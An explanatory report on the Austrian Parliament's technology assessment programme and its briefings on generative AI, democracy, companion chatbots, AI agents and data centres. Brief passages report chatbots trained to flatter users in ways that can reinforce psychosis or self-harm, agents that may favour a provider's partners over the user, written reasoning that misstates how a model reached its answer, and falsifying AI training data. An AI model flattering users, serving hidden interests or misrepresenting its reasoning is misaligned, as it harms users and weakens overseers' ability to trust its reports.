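# The Austrian Parliament's foresight and technology assessment reports on artificial intelligence

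## How the programme began and how it works

Since 2017 the Austrian Parliament has paid research institutes to monitor scientific and technical developments and report on them, in German, every spring and autumn. The work draws on technology assessment (TA) and foresight. TA studies the likely effects of a technology on society, the environment, the economy and the law to inform decisions. Foresight is the structured study of possible futures, meant to show what people can still shape. Each half-yearly monitoring report is a collection of briefings on single topics, with each briefing about six pages long in recent years. Parliament can also commission a full study, a longer investigation of a single subject.

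The Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) of the Austrian Academy of Sciences in Vienna has led the work throughout. Until the end of 2022 it worked with the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT), a research organisation with experience in foresight. Since then it has worked with the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. The institutes write for members of parliament and their staff, mainly in the National Council, the directly elected chamber. They often write for its Committee on Science, Research and Digitalisation (ITA, 2025).

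### Origins, 1972 to 2016

Parliamentary technology assessment began in the United States, where Congress founded an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to get independent advice. A new majority closed it in 1995. By then the parliaments of France (from 1983), the Netherlands (1986), Britain (1989) and Germany (1990) had bodies of their own. According to Nentwich and Fuchs (2018), in *Drei Jahrzehnte institutionalisierte TA in Österreich*, the physicist Ernst Braun argued in Vienna in October 1984 for an institute on the American model. The Academy of Sciences set up a working group the next year, which grew into ITA, an academy institute with no tie to Parliament. Nentwich and Fuchs report two explanations that others had offered for why the American model did not transfer to Europe: European administrations tend to be stronger than their parliaments, and European scientists and politicians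 kept a wary distance from each other. Both authors worked at ITA, Nentwich as its director, and they acknowledge that they write as insiders.

In 1993 ITA joined European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA), the network of bodies that assess technology for parliaments. For more than twenty years afterwards it had no standing commission from the Austrian Parliament.

That began to change in October 2014, when ITA and AIT started a project to work out what a permanent service might look like. *Acht aktuelle Themen mit hoher parlamentarischer Relevanz und großer Reichweite im Parlament* (Biegelbauer, Fröhlich et al., 2016) records that the parliamentary administration commissioned the work on the basis of a six-party decision, so it did not depend on the government majority. The researchers talked to members, their staff and officials of the administration. According to ITA's *The role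 of technology assessment in handling social challenges*, they used interviews and workshops to establish what members needed, then mapped the research and technology issues likely to matter most to Parliament in the following years. The project also produced a comparison of 15 TA institutions around the world, including whether they sit inside or outside parliament, who funds them, how they choose topics and what part members play. In December 2015 the team delivered a 148-page final report, which proposed a permanent advisory service and catalogued the products it could offer.

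The project included a pilot study on Industry 4.0, the networking of machines on the factory floor and along the supply chain, which Austrians were then debating because of its possible effects on jobs. According to *Foresight and technology assessment for the Austrian Parliament* (2019), an article in the journal *Futures*, the researchers had to develop and test a way of supporting the parliamentary committee on research, technology and innovation. They also had to give the committee and the public usable material on Industry 4.0, including findings on the skills workers would need and on safety and security. They developed the study with the members in several rounds. AIT lists the article among its own publications, so this account also comes from people close to the work.

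In May 2016, two months before the project ended, the team added a supplement with four pages on each of eight topics. It was meant to persuade members, who tended to treat technology as a matter for research policy. Biegelbauer and colleagues wanted to show how far each topic affected the work of other committees, so they drew up a table of the topics against ten policy areas.

AI appears under one of the eight topics, algorithmic decision-making. Biegelbauer and colleagues wrote that software could in many cases recognise writing, speech and patterns about as well as people do, and that such systems might displace a considerable share of jobs in the coming decades. They were more troubled by the political effect of building criteria into software, which can hide the interests behind a decision so that nobody can question them. They compared the force of such rules to lawmaking without democratic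 legitimacy. They also wrote that a system which acts on correlations will sometimes act on a false basis, because not every correlation is causal. Their examples were loans that cost more in poor neighbourhoods, online prices that change with the customer's device, high-frequency trading, and predictive policing, in which the police use data to forecast crimes. Their table has an entry for the topic under all ten policy areas, from health to the interior ministry's field.

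### The first contract, 2017 to 2022

Parliament then put the service out to tender, and a jury chose ITA and AIT. ITA's *Technology assessment for the Austrian Parliament* gives the terms as three years and 200,000 euros a year, with short studies to be ordered separately. Michael Nentwich, ITA's director, said that Parliament now had "an additional ear and eye" for technological change. This modest budget partly explains the method described below.

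*Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Nentwich, Schaper-Rinkel and colleagues, 2017) came out in November 2017 as the first of six monitoring reports planned under the contract up to 2020. The two institutes divided the search. AIT started from problems in the world and used a matrix to match new technologies to the United Nations' sustainable development goals they could help meet, with a horizon of ten years or more. ITA started from the technologies and looked for problems they might cause, with a horizon of up to five years. Nentwich and colleagues reasoned that the two approaches together would catch developments on which politicians might have to act in the short or medium term.

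The contract ran past its original term. ITA's *Semiannual reports and short studies on current issues and trends*, the project page for this period, dates the work from July 2017 to November 2022 and describes two reports a year, each covering four topics in more depth. The institutes kept the older topics in the document and updated them, so it grew from 326 pages in May 2021 to 396 a year later and 428 in November 2022, by which time it covered 140 topics. That is long for a service meant to give members a quick overview, though Parliament's website also carries each topic as a separate file.

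Four full studies came out of these topics, none of them about AI. ITA's *Press conference foresight and technology assessment for the Austrian Parliament* lists them: intermediate storage of electric energy (2019), 5G mobile communications and health (2020), cybersecurity (2021), and secure power supply and the prevention of blackouts (2022).

### AI in the reports of 2017 to 2022

For the 2017 report, ITA's researchers sorted more than 200 developments into 25 clusters, including AI, robotics and big data. None of the 30 topics they selected has AI in its title. The report covers AI through its uses: algorithmic policing, security robots, robots in farming, social bots as companions, and automated legal advice. The four subjects that the institutes treated in depth were artificial life, blockchains, functional food from the laboratory, and virtual and augmented reality.

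Five years on, AI had topics of its own. Nentwich, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung*, closed the first contract with an overview of all 140 topics under eight headings that follow the work of Parliament, and AI turns up under most of those they fill with digital matters:

| Field of parliamentary work | Topics in which AI or algorithms play a part |
|---|---|
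| Parliament and democracy | Automated journalism, deepfakes, transparent algorithms |
| Work, health and social affairs | AI diagnosis |
| Education, science and culture | AI art, decentralised AI learning, social bots |
| Budget and finance | Automated investment advice |
| EU and foreign policy | AI diplomacy |

They called the need for transparency, ethical criteria and democratic control obvious in the case of algorithmic discrimination, where software treats groups of people unfairly. They were less definite about medicine. They wrote that AI might in some areas diagnose more accurately than experienced doctors, which would benefit patients and staff. But if the state set no rules, they added, companies with mainly commercial interests could establish practices that society might not want. The overview treats machine-generated text as a matter of journalism and machine-generated images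 as a matter of forgery and art, rather than treating both as one technology with effects across all these fields.

ITA and AIT's *KI-Diplomatie?* (2022) shows how the institutes handled a single AI topic in those years. Nentwich wrote the two-page briefing in May 2022 and updated it that November. It starts from a forecast by the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, a Swiss foundation, that diplomacy would become more scientific. For a good while yet, Nentwich wrote, this would mean diplomats using computers to analyse a situation and their options, rather than AI agents negotiating with one another. There is plenty of data for this, since the United Nations keeps records of its debates and there are global databases on population, trade and finance. Analysts were already using text mining to check whether a state's statements stayed consistent over time.

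Nentwich raised a doubt about nearly every promise. Public records may reveal little about a field in which so much happens in secret. Game theory helps negotiators only if all parties act rationally. Software that estimates the risk of conflict from past conflicts cannot predict unexpected events, which diplomats would most want to know about. AI might test whether information is genuine, but it can also produce forgeries, so an arms race could follow. Nentwich ended by noting that nobody had yet thoroughly assessed these tools in international relations. The briefing's reasoning is clear and still useful. It contains no original data and recommends only further research, but it had little room for more in two pages.

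### The second contract and the change of partner

On 22 November 2022 ITA won the contract again, this time with ITAS, which has run the German Bundestag's technology assessment office for decades. ITA's *To be continued* (2022) presents the decision as a step from a pilot phase to something more permanent. It gives the term as three years, again with two reports a year and studies to follow. ITA's announcement does not explain why AIT left.

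Nentwich announced that the team would use quantitative content analysis (the statistical evaluation of large bodies of text) for the first time and that Parliament's web pages on the topics would be redesigned. The number of new topics per report rose from four to between four and eight, and lately it has been six. ITA began offering English versions in 2025. According to ITA's *Larvae as plant protection?* (2026), Parliament's website has nearly 200 topics, with English texts for those from 2023 to May 2025; the six newest are in German only.

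The three-year agreement, at two reports a year, covered six reports from May 2023 to November 2025. The sixth was *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Fischer, Gudowsky-Blatakes and colleagues, 2025). The same two institutes published a seventh in May 2026, again commissioned by Parliament, but it is unclear under which contract. The project page for the current cooperation, ITA's *Semiannual reports and short studies on current issues and trends*, has no end date and does not mention a renewal, and ITA does not seem to have announced one. The existing agreement may have been extended, as the first contract also ran well past its three years, but a new contract is equally possible.

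### How the institutes choose six topics

The fullest account of the current procedure is in that seventh report, Fischer, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung*. The procedure begins with researchers searching journals, conference proceedings, the databases of other TA bodies, trend reports by international organisations and consultancies, and Austrian sources such as the government's own research and technology report. They also draw on their professional networks. In parallel, RS-Lynx uses AI to detect trends in press, broadcasting, podcasts and social media, and TIM, a European Commission text-mining platform, covers scientific publications, patent applications and EU research projects. The result is a long list of developments that are on the international agenda or have just begun to attract notice.

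A team from both institutes then assesses the list and keeps developments that might call for political action. These include developments that could harm health, the environment or the legal order, and those that could do good if the state supported them. Next, the researchers check the list against Parliament's expected agenda for the following six to 18 months. They skipped this step in November 2017 because the National Council had only just formed after an election and had no agenda.

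With the calendar in hand, they test each remaining topic for relevance, on three criteria:

- **Substance.** The development must have the potential to influence society markedly, over a horizon of roughly ten years. Basic research counts only if Parliament may have to act on it in the short or medium term. Technology has a wide meaning here and takes in new uses of old techniques, and even social innovations that deliberately do with less technology.
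- **Austria.** Either Austrian firms and researchers have particular strengths in the field, or the country's circumstances make a need for action foreseeable.
- **Parliament's work.** The topic should fall within Parliament's powers, and the team prefers topics that concern several committees at once. It also favours those where a need for action is coming into view but the administration, the social partners (the employers' and employees' organisations) and civil society have not yet noticed it.

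Experts choose the final six topics at a workshop. They also ask whether others have already studied each topic enough, whether the development is realistic, and whether a scientific or public debate has at least begun. They want variety across the report, so a strong topic can presumably lose out to one from a neglected field. The authors research the six topics in depth and write the briefings only after the workshop, so the choice rests on preliminary reading.

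Two of these tests are in tension, because a topic is especially welcome if no other actor in Austria has noticed it, yet some debate about it should already exist. The team can satisfy both by picking up discussions that are under way abroad but have not reached Austria, and the source list suits that purpose well. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the team discards. For 2017, Nentwich and colleagues reported more than 200 developments at the start of ITA's search and 30 topics at the end of the joint selection. Fischer and colleagues give no such numbers for 2026 and do not name the discarded topics.

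The authors review old topics every 18 months. In May 2026 they checked and updated twelve briefings from the reports of May 2023 and November 2024. On that schedule, the 2023 briefings were due for their second review. The interval matters more for AI than for green concrete, another of the twelve topics, because a briefing on a fast-moving system may be badly out of date before its next review.

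### Existing sources, and the institutes' own use of AI

The method's main limit is its reliance on published work. Fischer and colleagues write that they lack the resources to gather primary data on future developments through patent analysis, bibliographic methods or broad surveys of key actors. This limit is slightly less strict in practice, because the TIM platform searches patent applications and publications directly. But the programme makes no measurements of its own, and its view of the future depends on what others have forecast. The specific sources for May 2026 included trend lists by the consultancies Gartner and Deloitte and by the Dubai Future Foundation. Consultancies sell advice on the technologies they rank, so the researchers have to correct for that initial enthusiasm in the later steps, when they judge realism and look for harm.

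The institutes also use AI in their own work. According to Fischer and colleagues, they do not use it to produce text fully automatically or to conceive topics, but they do use various AI applications to improve their language, translate and support literature searches. The authors take full responsibility for what they publish. This rule is sensible, but its limits are somewhat unclear. A program that detects trends for the long list has some influence on which topics the team considers, even if people make every later choice. The phrase "fully automatically" also leaves room for AI to draft parts of a text. Apart from the two search programs, the authors do not name the tools or mark the passages in which they used them, so a member of parliament cannot tell from a briefing what part AI had in it. Others in the field are also discussing this practice. ITA's publication database, *Suche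 nach Publikationen*, lists a 2026 book chapter by Christine Milchrahm, Jutta Jahnel and others that pools practical experience with generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) as a tool for policy advice.

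## Generative AI and democracy, from briefing to full study, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in fluent prose, in November 2022. Jaro Krieger-Lamina of ITA explained the technology to members of parliament in a briefing for the May 2023 monitoring report. ITA has revised that briefing twice, and between the two revisions it completed a full study of how generative AI could affect democracy.

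### The briefing and its revisions

Krieger-Lamina opened with the "Chess Turk", a supposedly thinking automaton shown in Vienna in 1769 with a human player hidden inside. The similarly sceptical account of ChatGPT that follows describes a system that strings fragments of words together according to probabilities derived from huge amounts of training data. Users get the impression that it has understood them, but in Krieger-Lamina's view it understands nothing and its answers are often wrong.

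The briefing's main warning is that generative AI's answers are too unreliable for scientific questions but plausible enough for most readers to accept as news. Faking a photograph used to take time and skill, so fakes were rare and people came to treat pictures as proof. Now almost anyone can produce convincing forgeries in any quantity. Krieger-Lamina added that criminals could write malicious code in thousands of slightly different variants, or tailor fraud to millions of individuals. Providers also disclose little about their training data, so outsiders can hardly tell what bias a system has or whether somebody has manipulated it to serve foreign interests. Krieger-Lamina advised against using the systems in most professional settings.

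The briefing recommended that Parliament regulate the use of AI in schools and public administration, coordinate with the European Union on its AI Act (then still under negotiation), review national research funding and plan an education campaign. It called AI-generated fake news a great danger to democracy, but none of its proposals dealt with elections or political advertising.

The November 2024 version of ÖAW-ITA's *Generative Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) keeps the original publication year and most of the original text. Krieger-Lamina added discussion of fabricated scientific papers, chatbots as a cheap substitute for psychotherapy, and simulated conversations with the dead. Krieger-Lamina also sharply criticised the Austrian government for replacing the written paper required for the school-leaving examination with a project that need not be a text, arguing that this had indefinitely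 postponed a necessary debate about AI. The list of example systems still included Bard, which Google had by then renamed Gemini.

Fischer and colleagues changed far more in May 2026, when the briefing also got a new title, "Generative AI and democracy". Some of the earlier judgements disappeared:

| Subject | May 2023 | November 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in most professional settings | Not advisable | Not advisable | No such advice |
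| Machines that surpass people in everything | Certainly not close | Still far off | No estimate; AI agents feed the worry |
| Malicious code | A possible use | A possible use | An actual use, along with finding security flaws |
| Main proposals | Research projects, education campaign | Evaluation of current projects, training for workers | Permanent independent monitoring, a study of mental health |

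The new material covers the large number of sexualised images of children that the chatbot Grok produced on the platform X, and Albania's appointment of an AI system as procurement minister. Fischer and colleagues also warn that providers train chatbots to agree with and flatter users, which can reinforce psychosis or self-harm. They want Austria to consider a centre like Denmark's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society, which does interdisciplinary research and regularly reviews new developments for politicians and the public. All three versions include the judgement that such systems cannot give reliable information on scientific questions, which is outdated now that AI systems produce original results in mathematics.

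### The full study: question, method and scope

ITA announced the study in February 2024 and finished it in January 2025, and it came out that March. All parliamentary groups had agreed to commission it. Michael Nentwich led the work with five ITA colleagues, Krieger-Lamina among them, and Jutta Jahnel of ITAS. *Generative KI und Demokratie* (Nentwich, Bettin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the members' question of how a democracy can deal with this new way of manipulating information and how people can recognise it.

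The researchers searched academic and popular literature, policy papers, legal texts and the press, and gathered further opinions and expertise through interviews and a workshop. They then sorted the many proposals for dealing with generative AI and condensed them in several steps into conclusions for Parliament. The study is therefore a synthesis of existing work, and it relies heavily on a 2024 Swiss technology assessment of deepfakes. The Swiss report runs to more than 400 pages and the Austrian study to about 125. The researchers advise readers in a hurry to read ten pages of the study closely and skim the margin notes in the rest.

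The paper takes as its point of reference Austria's liberal, representative democracy, in which voters can choose freely only if nobody has covertly manipulated the debate beforehand. It focuses on disinformation, defined as false or misleading information that people spread to deceive. Misinformation is the same kind of content spread without that intent. The paper briefly covers generative AI's effects on the environment, work, education and copyright. It does not cover how exaggerated hopes of salvation and fears of doom distort the debate about AI itself.

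Fischer and colleagues later pointed to an issue that the study had treated less fully, the growing use of chatbots by politicians and officials to gather and prepare information. A chatbot's answers can differ considerably with the wording of the request. Values built into the system could thus enter legislation unnoticed, and Fischer and colleagues doubt that a vague requirement of "human oversight" would prevent it.

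### Four fields of opportunity

The first field is journalism, where Austria's public broadcaster ORF has a prize-winning tool, AiDitor, that turns researched material into online articles, radio scripts and social media posts, and translates into more than 40 languages. Personalised news might also win back people who avoid the news because it depresses or bores them. Nentwich and colleagues cite research suggesting that new tasks will quickly fill the time such tools save, and add that publishers may simply cut staff.

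Generative AI could also make political information easier to access by translating it, putting it into plain language and summarising long documents. An Austrian association already runs a website that summarises speeches and decisions of the National Council.

A third hope is that AI can help people find agreement in debates. In 2022 Austria's citizens' climate council used the platform Pol.is to look for agreement among more than 5,000 people. The software maps who agrees with whom and highlights statements that could win support across groups. But people may accept a consensus text written by AI because it sounds friendly or authoritative, without actually agreeing with it.

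The fourth field is everyday political work, such as taking minutes and analysing documents. The study describes a small practical test from Germany, where organisers of a university conference in Baden-Württemberg used ChatGPT in March 2024 to document and analyse the talks. This was quick and cheap, but ChatGPT reproduced verbatim quotations so unreliably that a person had to check its output. That is a serious defect for parliamentary minutes, which consist largely of what people said.

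The chapter's long lists make its evidence look stronger than it is. Several of the examples, including Pol.is, use older kinds of machine learning or don't need generative AI. According to the chapter, none of the benefits will come about without deliberate effort.

### How the risks work

Debate on social media was distorted before generative AI arrived. Commercial platforms rank posts to keep users on the site, which often favours controversial material, and networks of fake accounts exploit this. Generative AI lowers the cost of making such material. For example, a local branch of the German party AfD used a synthetic face for "Dr. Stefanie Müller", a fictitious member who explained on Instagram why she had joined.

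Nentwich and colleagues also describe distortions that can arise without malicious use. A system trained on unbalanced data repeats the imbalance. If its output is used to train later systems, errors accumulate and the results grow more alike, which could narrow the range of opinion. They cite a 2023 finding that ChatGPT's texts leaned towards the liberal left, which would be awkward in parliamentary advice because it has to be non-partisan.

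Deepfakes are images, sound recordings or videos made or altered with AI that falsely appear authentic. Politicians are obvious targets. A forged recording can harm its victim psychologically and financially, and forgeries aimed at parties or news media can damage trust in those institutions.

Political microtargeting means sending different messages to finely divided groups of voters. Generative AI can write a separate text for each recipient, add a suitable picture and choose the channel. Nentwich and colleagues stress the danger that a party could promise one thing to one group and the opposite to another, without either group seeing the other's message.

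Corporate power is concentrated for economic reasons. Training large systems takes enormous amounts of computing power and data, which favours companies that already have both, as well as chip makers and data centre owners. The companies that train these systems also choose the training data and tune the finished system, which gives them influence over what users read. States have less room to act when a few foreign firms supply the technology.

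Foreign governments can use generative AI for hybrid threats, the study's term for hostile acts short of conventional military force. They can easily scale up disinformation campaigns without entering the country. Criminals use similar tools to impersonate people and to blackmail or intimidate politicians. They can also attack the AI systems themselves by stealing or falsifying the data the systems use. Nentwich and colleagues treat all six risks together as a threat to digital sovereignty, the ability of states and citizens to decide for themselves in a digital world.

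### Detection and invented answers

The members had asked how to recognise manipulation, and the technical answer is discouraging. One approach is to label content when it is created. A program can write an image's origin into its metadata, but social media platforms usually delete metadata when a user uploads the file. It can also embed an invisible watermark, but the mark has to survive compression, cropping and deliberate attack, and some researchers argue that a robust watermark is impossible in principle. A provider can store a fingerprint, a short value calculated from the file, in a database, but even a slight change to the file changes the fingerprint, and the match fails. Cameras can sign their pictures cryptographically, but a photographer can still take a genuine picture of a staged scene.

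The other approach is to look for traces in unlabelled content, such as blurred teeth or lips that do not quite match the sound. These traces become rarer as generators improve, and detectors usually return a probability rather than a yes or no. Nentwich and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which 14 programs for detecting AI-written text produced many false results and were very easy to fool. False accusations also hurt innocent people, who have no means of proving that they did not use AI.

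According to the study's German summary, it will probably remain almost impossible, even in the long run, to identify AI-made content *unambiguously* by technical means. The English summary is looser and less reliable, with the wording that identification "might soon be impossible". A detector that is right most of the time provides poor evidence against an individual, but it may still help a platform or newsroom decide what to check first.

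Generative AI systems choose words by probability, with some randomness that developers add deliberately. They can therefore produce a false statement whenever it makes a likely sequence of words, even when summarising a text the user has supplied. Nentwich and colleagues conclude that nobody can rule out such errors, usually called hallucinations, in principle. This conclusion gives no error rate, and the researchers expect combinations with other kinds of software to reduce the problem. They go too far when they write, citing a 2020 paper, that users should expect no abstraction or logical problem-solving from such systems, a claim that newer models have made outdated.

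### Evidence on elections and persuasion

Despite the study's warnings, Nentwich and colleagues write that nobody could yet speak of large-scale use of these tools in Austria or Europe, or call them a massive problem there. Their best evidence comes from 2024, when many countries held elections. The magazine WIRED collected 78 examples of generative AI in elections around the world, and researchers at Princeton University examined them. The researchers often found no intent to mislead, and the deceptive examples would not have cost much more to make with ordinary editing software or actors.

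Nentwich and colleagues reasonably caution that public awareness may have held the number down, that campaigners may still be learning, and that WIRED could not count forgeries in private channels or ones so good that nobody noticed them. They also contrast the Princeton analysis with a report by the American organisation NewsGuard, which in spring 2023 found almost fifty websites in seven languages that apparently passed off large amounts of AI-written text as news. But a count of websites is weak evidence of how many people read them. Neither source measures anything in Austria, so the finding for Austria rests mainly on the absence of known cases.

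Later research broadly supports the study's restraint about deepfakes. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025) argued that warnings about generative AI and elections went beyond the evidence. Experiments on persuasion are more worrying, though they suggest a different mechanism from the study's. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Additional training for persuasiveness made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

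*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations shifted preferences more than video advertisements typically do, and the chatbots persuaded people mainly by offering facts and evidence, some of it incorrect. The effect in a real election is likely to be smaller, because participants had agreed to a conversation and most voters would probably not agree to one with a campaign's chatbot. Even so, the results fit poorly with the Austrian study's emphasis on emotive pictures and psychological targeting. The Austrian study does describe a campaign chatbot, Ashley, which can hold individual telephone conversations with American voters, but it does so in the chapter on opportunities.

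### Options and conclusions for Parliament

Nentwich and colleagues sort the possible responses into regulatory, organisational and technical ones. Some of the regulation already exists. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content in a form that machines can read, and the Digital Services Act provides for conspicuous labels on very large platforms. Organisational measures include fact-checking and teaching people how AI works, and technical ones include watermarks and detectors. The authors hold that law alone will not be enough, especially as the technical means of enforcing a labelling duty are so weak. Their conclusions for Parliament accordingly range widely:

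| Area | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Parliament and parties | A commission of inquiry on democracy and AI; a code of conduct for AI in politics |
| Citizens | Nationwide citizens' forums on basic questions of democracy; much more teaching of media and AI skills |
| Legislation to discuss | Platforms' responsibility for content; a general ban on political microtargeting; a ban on politically motivated deepfakes meant to cause harm |
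| Protection against manipulation | Comprehensive labelling; more explainable systems; support for fact-checking; closer coordination against hostile interference |
| Europe | A pioneering role for Austria in the EU; steps towards state digital sovereignty; a European platform for public debate |
| Research and development | Useful AI applications for politics; research on AI's effects; a yearly monitoring report on digital political communication in Austria |

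The two bans are listed as proposals for Parliament to discuss, which is weaker than a recommendation to enact them. The argument for banning microtargeting is that it allows deliberate manipulation through contradictory messages. Most observers, and even the European legislator, consider its effects problematic, and Nentwich and colleagues call the EU regulation on political advertising a first step. The argument for banning deepfakes is that they harm the people shown and damage trust in democratic institutions.

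A boxed case in the study shows how hard the second ban would be to draft. During the German election campaign, the Social Democratic member of parliament Bengt Bergt shared a deepfake of Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democrats' candidate for chancellor, telling viewers that his own party despises them. A banner warning of "artificial incompetence" marks the video as satire. Merz never made the statement, but anyone who reads the banner can see the joke, so the video is hardly disinformation under the study's definitions. If somebody cuts the banner off and passes the video on, viewers may well believe it. Nentwich and colleagues accept that the line between free expression and deception is often blurred.

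The proposed ban depends on intent to harm. The makers of the video presumably wanted to hurt Merz's chances, but most political satire has the same aim, so the ban would threaten legitimate criticism. Courts would also have to decide in the middle of a campaign what a politician's opponents had intended. The picture of the invented Dr. Müller is arguably more deceptive than the video, yet the ban would probably not cover it, because it injures no real person. A rule against passing off a forgery as genuine would suit both cases better.

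The main objection to the general ban on microtargeting is that it is disproportionate. The study itself cites research in five countries which found that most parties use neither advanced microtargeting nor complex message testing. A general ban could also stop a small party from reaching farmers or first-time voters cheaply, and it would do little against a persuasive chatbot that needs no personal data. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU in 2025, when the new regulation took effect, so a large part of paid political advertising there has already ended. Parties could still use microtargeting to make contradictory promises to different groups, and opponents cannot rebut messages they never see. But a public archive of every political advertisement would address that concern without forbidding anyone to target a particular group.

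The proposal for a yearly monitoring report deserves more attention than it has received in this argument. The report could establish whether and how often Austrian campaigns use deepfakes or targeted messages. Parliament would need to know that before judging whether either ban was worth the limits it would place on free speech.

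## Later reports on AI, 2024 to 2026

While ITA was still working on the democracy study, the institutes began to brief Parliament on narrower subjects, starting with chatbots that act as friends. Later briefings covered AI agents, data centres, tutoring software and jobs.

### Artificial companions

The briefing on "intelligent social agents" first appeared in November 2024, and Fischer and colleagues revised it in May 2026. The term covers chatbots such as Replika and character.ai, which offer conversation, advice or friendship. According to the revised briefing, these chatbots learn a user's preferences over time and adjust their answers accordingly. They are always available and do not judge, which may be why early studies found benefits for mental health.

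The same adaptability can do harm. It may reinforce psychosis, though models differ, and some respond to possibly psychotic ideas by advising users to seek help. Fischer and colleagues also report signs that flattery from chatbots makes people less willing to accept responsibility in a quarrel. A long memory and close personalisation could make the programs addictive. Fischer and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Fang and others, in which longer daily use was associated with more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with other people, though this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

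A chatbot's effects depend largely on its design. A company can build it to help users practise handling conflict or to keep them online for as long as possible. Users who have heard that a chatbot is caring trust it more and may benefit more, but they may also become more dependent on it.

Most chatbots for people in distress are not approved as medical devices. A psychologist from Klagenfurt launched an Austrian one, Mind Springs, in April 2026, and the Austrian psychotherapists' association has a working group on such tools. Otherwise, according to Fischer and colleagues, nobody in Austria has systematically studied the opportunities and risks. They want research on long-term effects and a check on whether existing law covers the risks. They also ask how providers could prove that a program works, and how clinics could use it without making access to human therapists less fair. This advice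 is cautious, given that the briefing mentions several suicides linked to heavy chatbot use. The briefing describes children as especially vulnerable but does not discuss age limits.

### Agents

Fabian Fischer wrote ITA's *KI-Agenten* (2025) for the May 2025 monitoring report. An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions more or less independently. Fischer calls the move from chatbots to agents the step "from talking to doing". For example, a chatbot can explain how to book a hotel, whereas an agent is supposed to make the booking.

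Most current agents are built around a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. Developers connect it to tools such as a web search, a company's documents or a browser in which it can click and fill in forms. The agent needs information about which tools it has and what each is for. In November 2024, the AI company Anthropic published a standard for such connections, the Model Context Protocol. The agent must also make a plan, carry it out and change it if necessary, or the user would have to prescribe every step. Several specialised agents can work together on larger tasks, and Google introduced a protocol in April 2025 that is meant to allow this even across companies. Fischer also describes "large action models", which learn from records of what users wanted and which steps achieved it, for example when copying data into a spreadsheet.

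Fischer's example of a complex task is a complete holiday booking, at a good price, in a free week and in accommodation that suits the traveller. The briefing names four risks:

- **Reliability.** Language models still invent things, and planning over several steps takes logical thinking, which Fischer calls "not exactly a strength" of generative AI. An agent's mistake does damage more directly than a chatbot's, and an agent that controls a robot could injure someone.
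- **Private data.** To be useful, an agent often needs a person's address book, calendar, emails and payment details. Running the AI on the user's own device reduces this risk.
- **Incentives.** A user cannot easily tell whether the agent has booked the cheapest flight or one from a business partner of the provider.
- **Liability.** It is unclear who pays when an agent makes a payment that the user did not intend, and which contracts an agent can validly conclude.

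The judgement on reasoning is out of date. Fischer based it on a test by Petrov and others, who gave language models the problems of the 2025 US mathematical olympiad. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, which Scott Aaronson described that month in *The Mathocalypse*. Agents can also complete much longer tasks without help. The evaluation organisation METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models could complete tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

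Fischer mistakenly treated the weakness of early 2025 models as inherent to the technology. The briefing also cites research by Anthropic showing that the reasoning a model writes down often does not match its answer, and Fischer concludes that "thinking" models only seem to pretend to think. But that research tests whether the written steps accurately describe how the model reached its answer, and a model can solve a problem correctly while describing its method misleadingly. The finding is therefore poor evidence that models cannot reason, though it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to supervise an agent by reading its reasoning.

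The warning about reliability has held up better. METR's figure is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, and few people would let an agent with that success rate spend their money. The other three risks do not depend on models being weak. A more capable agent will probably get access to more private data and sign more contracts, so these parts of the briefing have become more important since 2025.

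ITA finds that the EU's AI Act clearly covers agents, but that its strict requirements for high-risk systems probably don't generally apply to them. The Act could prohibit an agent that exploits vulnerable people. The Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of large platforms, may be more useful. Its definition of "virtual assistants" was written with Siri and Alexa in mind, but it also fits software that carries out tasks by giving access to other services. The EU could therefore regulate a provider of agents as a gatekeeper, but only if the company has enough market power. This would not help customers of small providers when an agent makes a mistake, such as buying the wrong ticket.

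Austria mostly imports AI agents, so Fischer concentrates on consumer protection and liability, where Parliament needs an overview quickly. If new laws prove unnecessary, Fischer recommends that the government's AI service desk at least publish clear guidelines for companies, providers and consumers. Fischer also proposes continuous monitoring of agents, beginning with a short study. Under the 18-month schedule for reviewing old topics, the briefing was not due for an update until November 2026, by which time agents had changed a great deal.

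### Data centres

The November 2025 report has two new AI topics. In the first, Fischer and colleagues explain why AI puts more strain on the environment than ordinary computing does. AI chips draw far more power in the same space, up to 30 times as much according to one data centre operator, and nearly all of it turns into heat. Air cooling reaches its limits at this density, so operators turn to water. Letting the water evaporate uses up a lot of it, while circulating it in a closed system saves water but takes more electricity.

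| Burden | Earlier figure | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for all data centres worldwide | About half the forecast | About 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly what Japan uses today |
| Greenhouse gases | 212 million tonnes in 2023 | 355 million tonnes in 2030 |
| Water for cooling | 175 billion litres in 2023 | 664 billion litres in 2030 |
| Electronic waste from generative AI | None given | 1.2 to 5 million tonnes in total from 2020 to 2030 |

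The electricity forecast comes from the International Energy Agency. The figures for greenhouse gases and water come from a study by the Öko-Institut, a German research institute, and Greenpeace, which campaigns on the subject. The briefing's summary wrongly limits the doubling of electricity demand to AI data centres. In the main text, it applies to data centres of all kinds.

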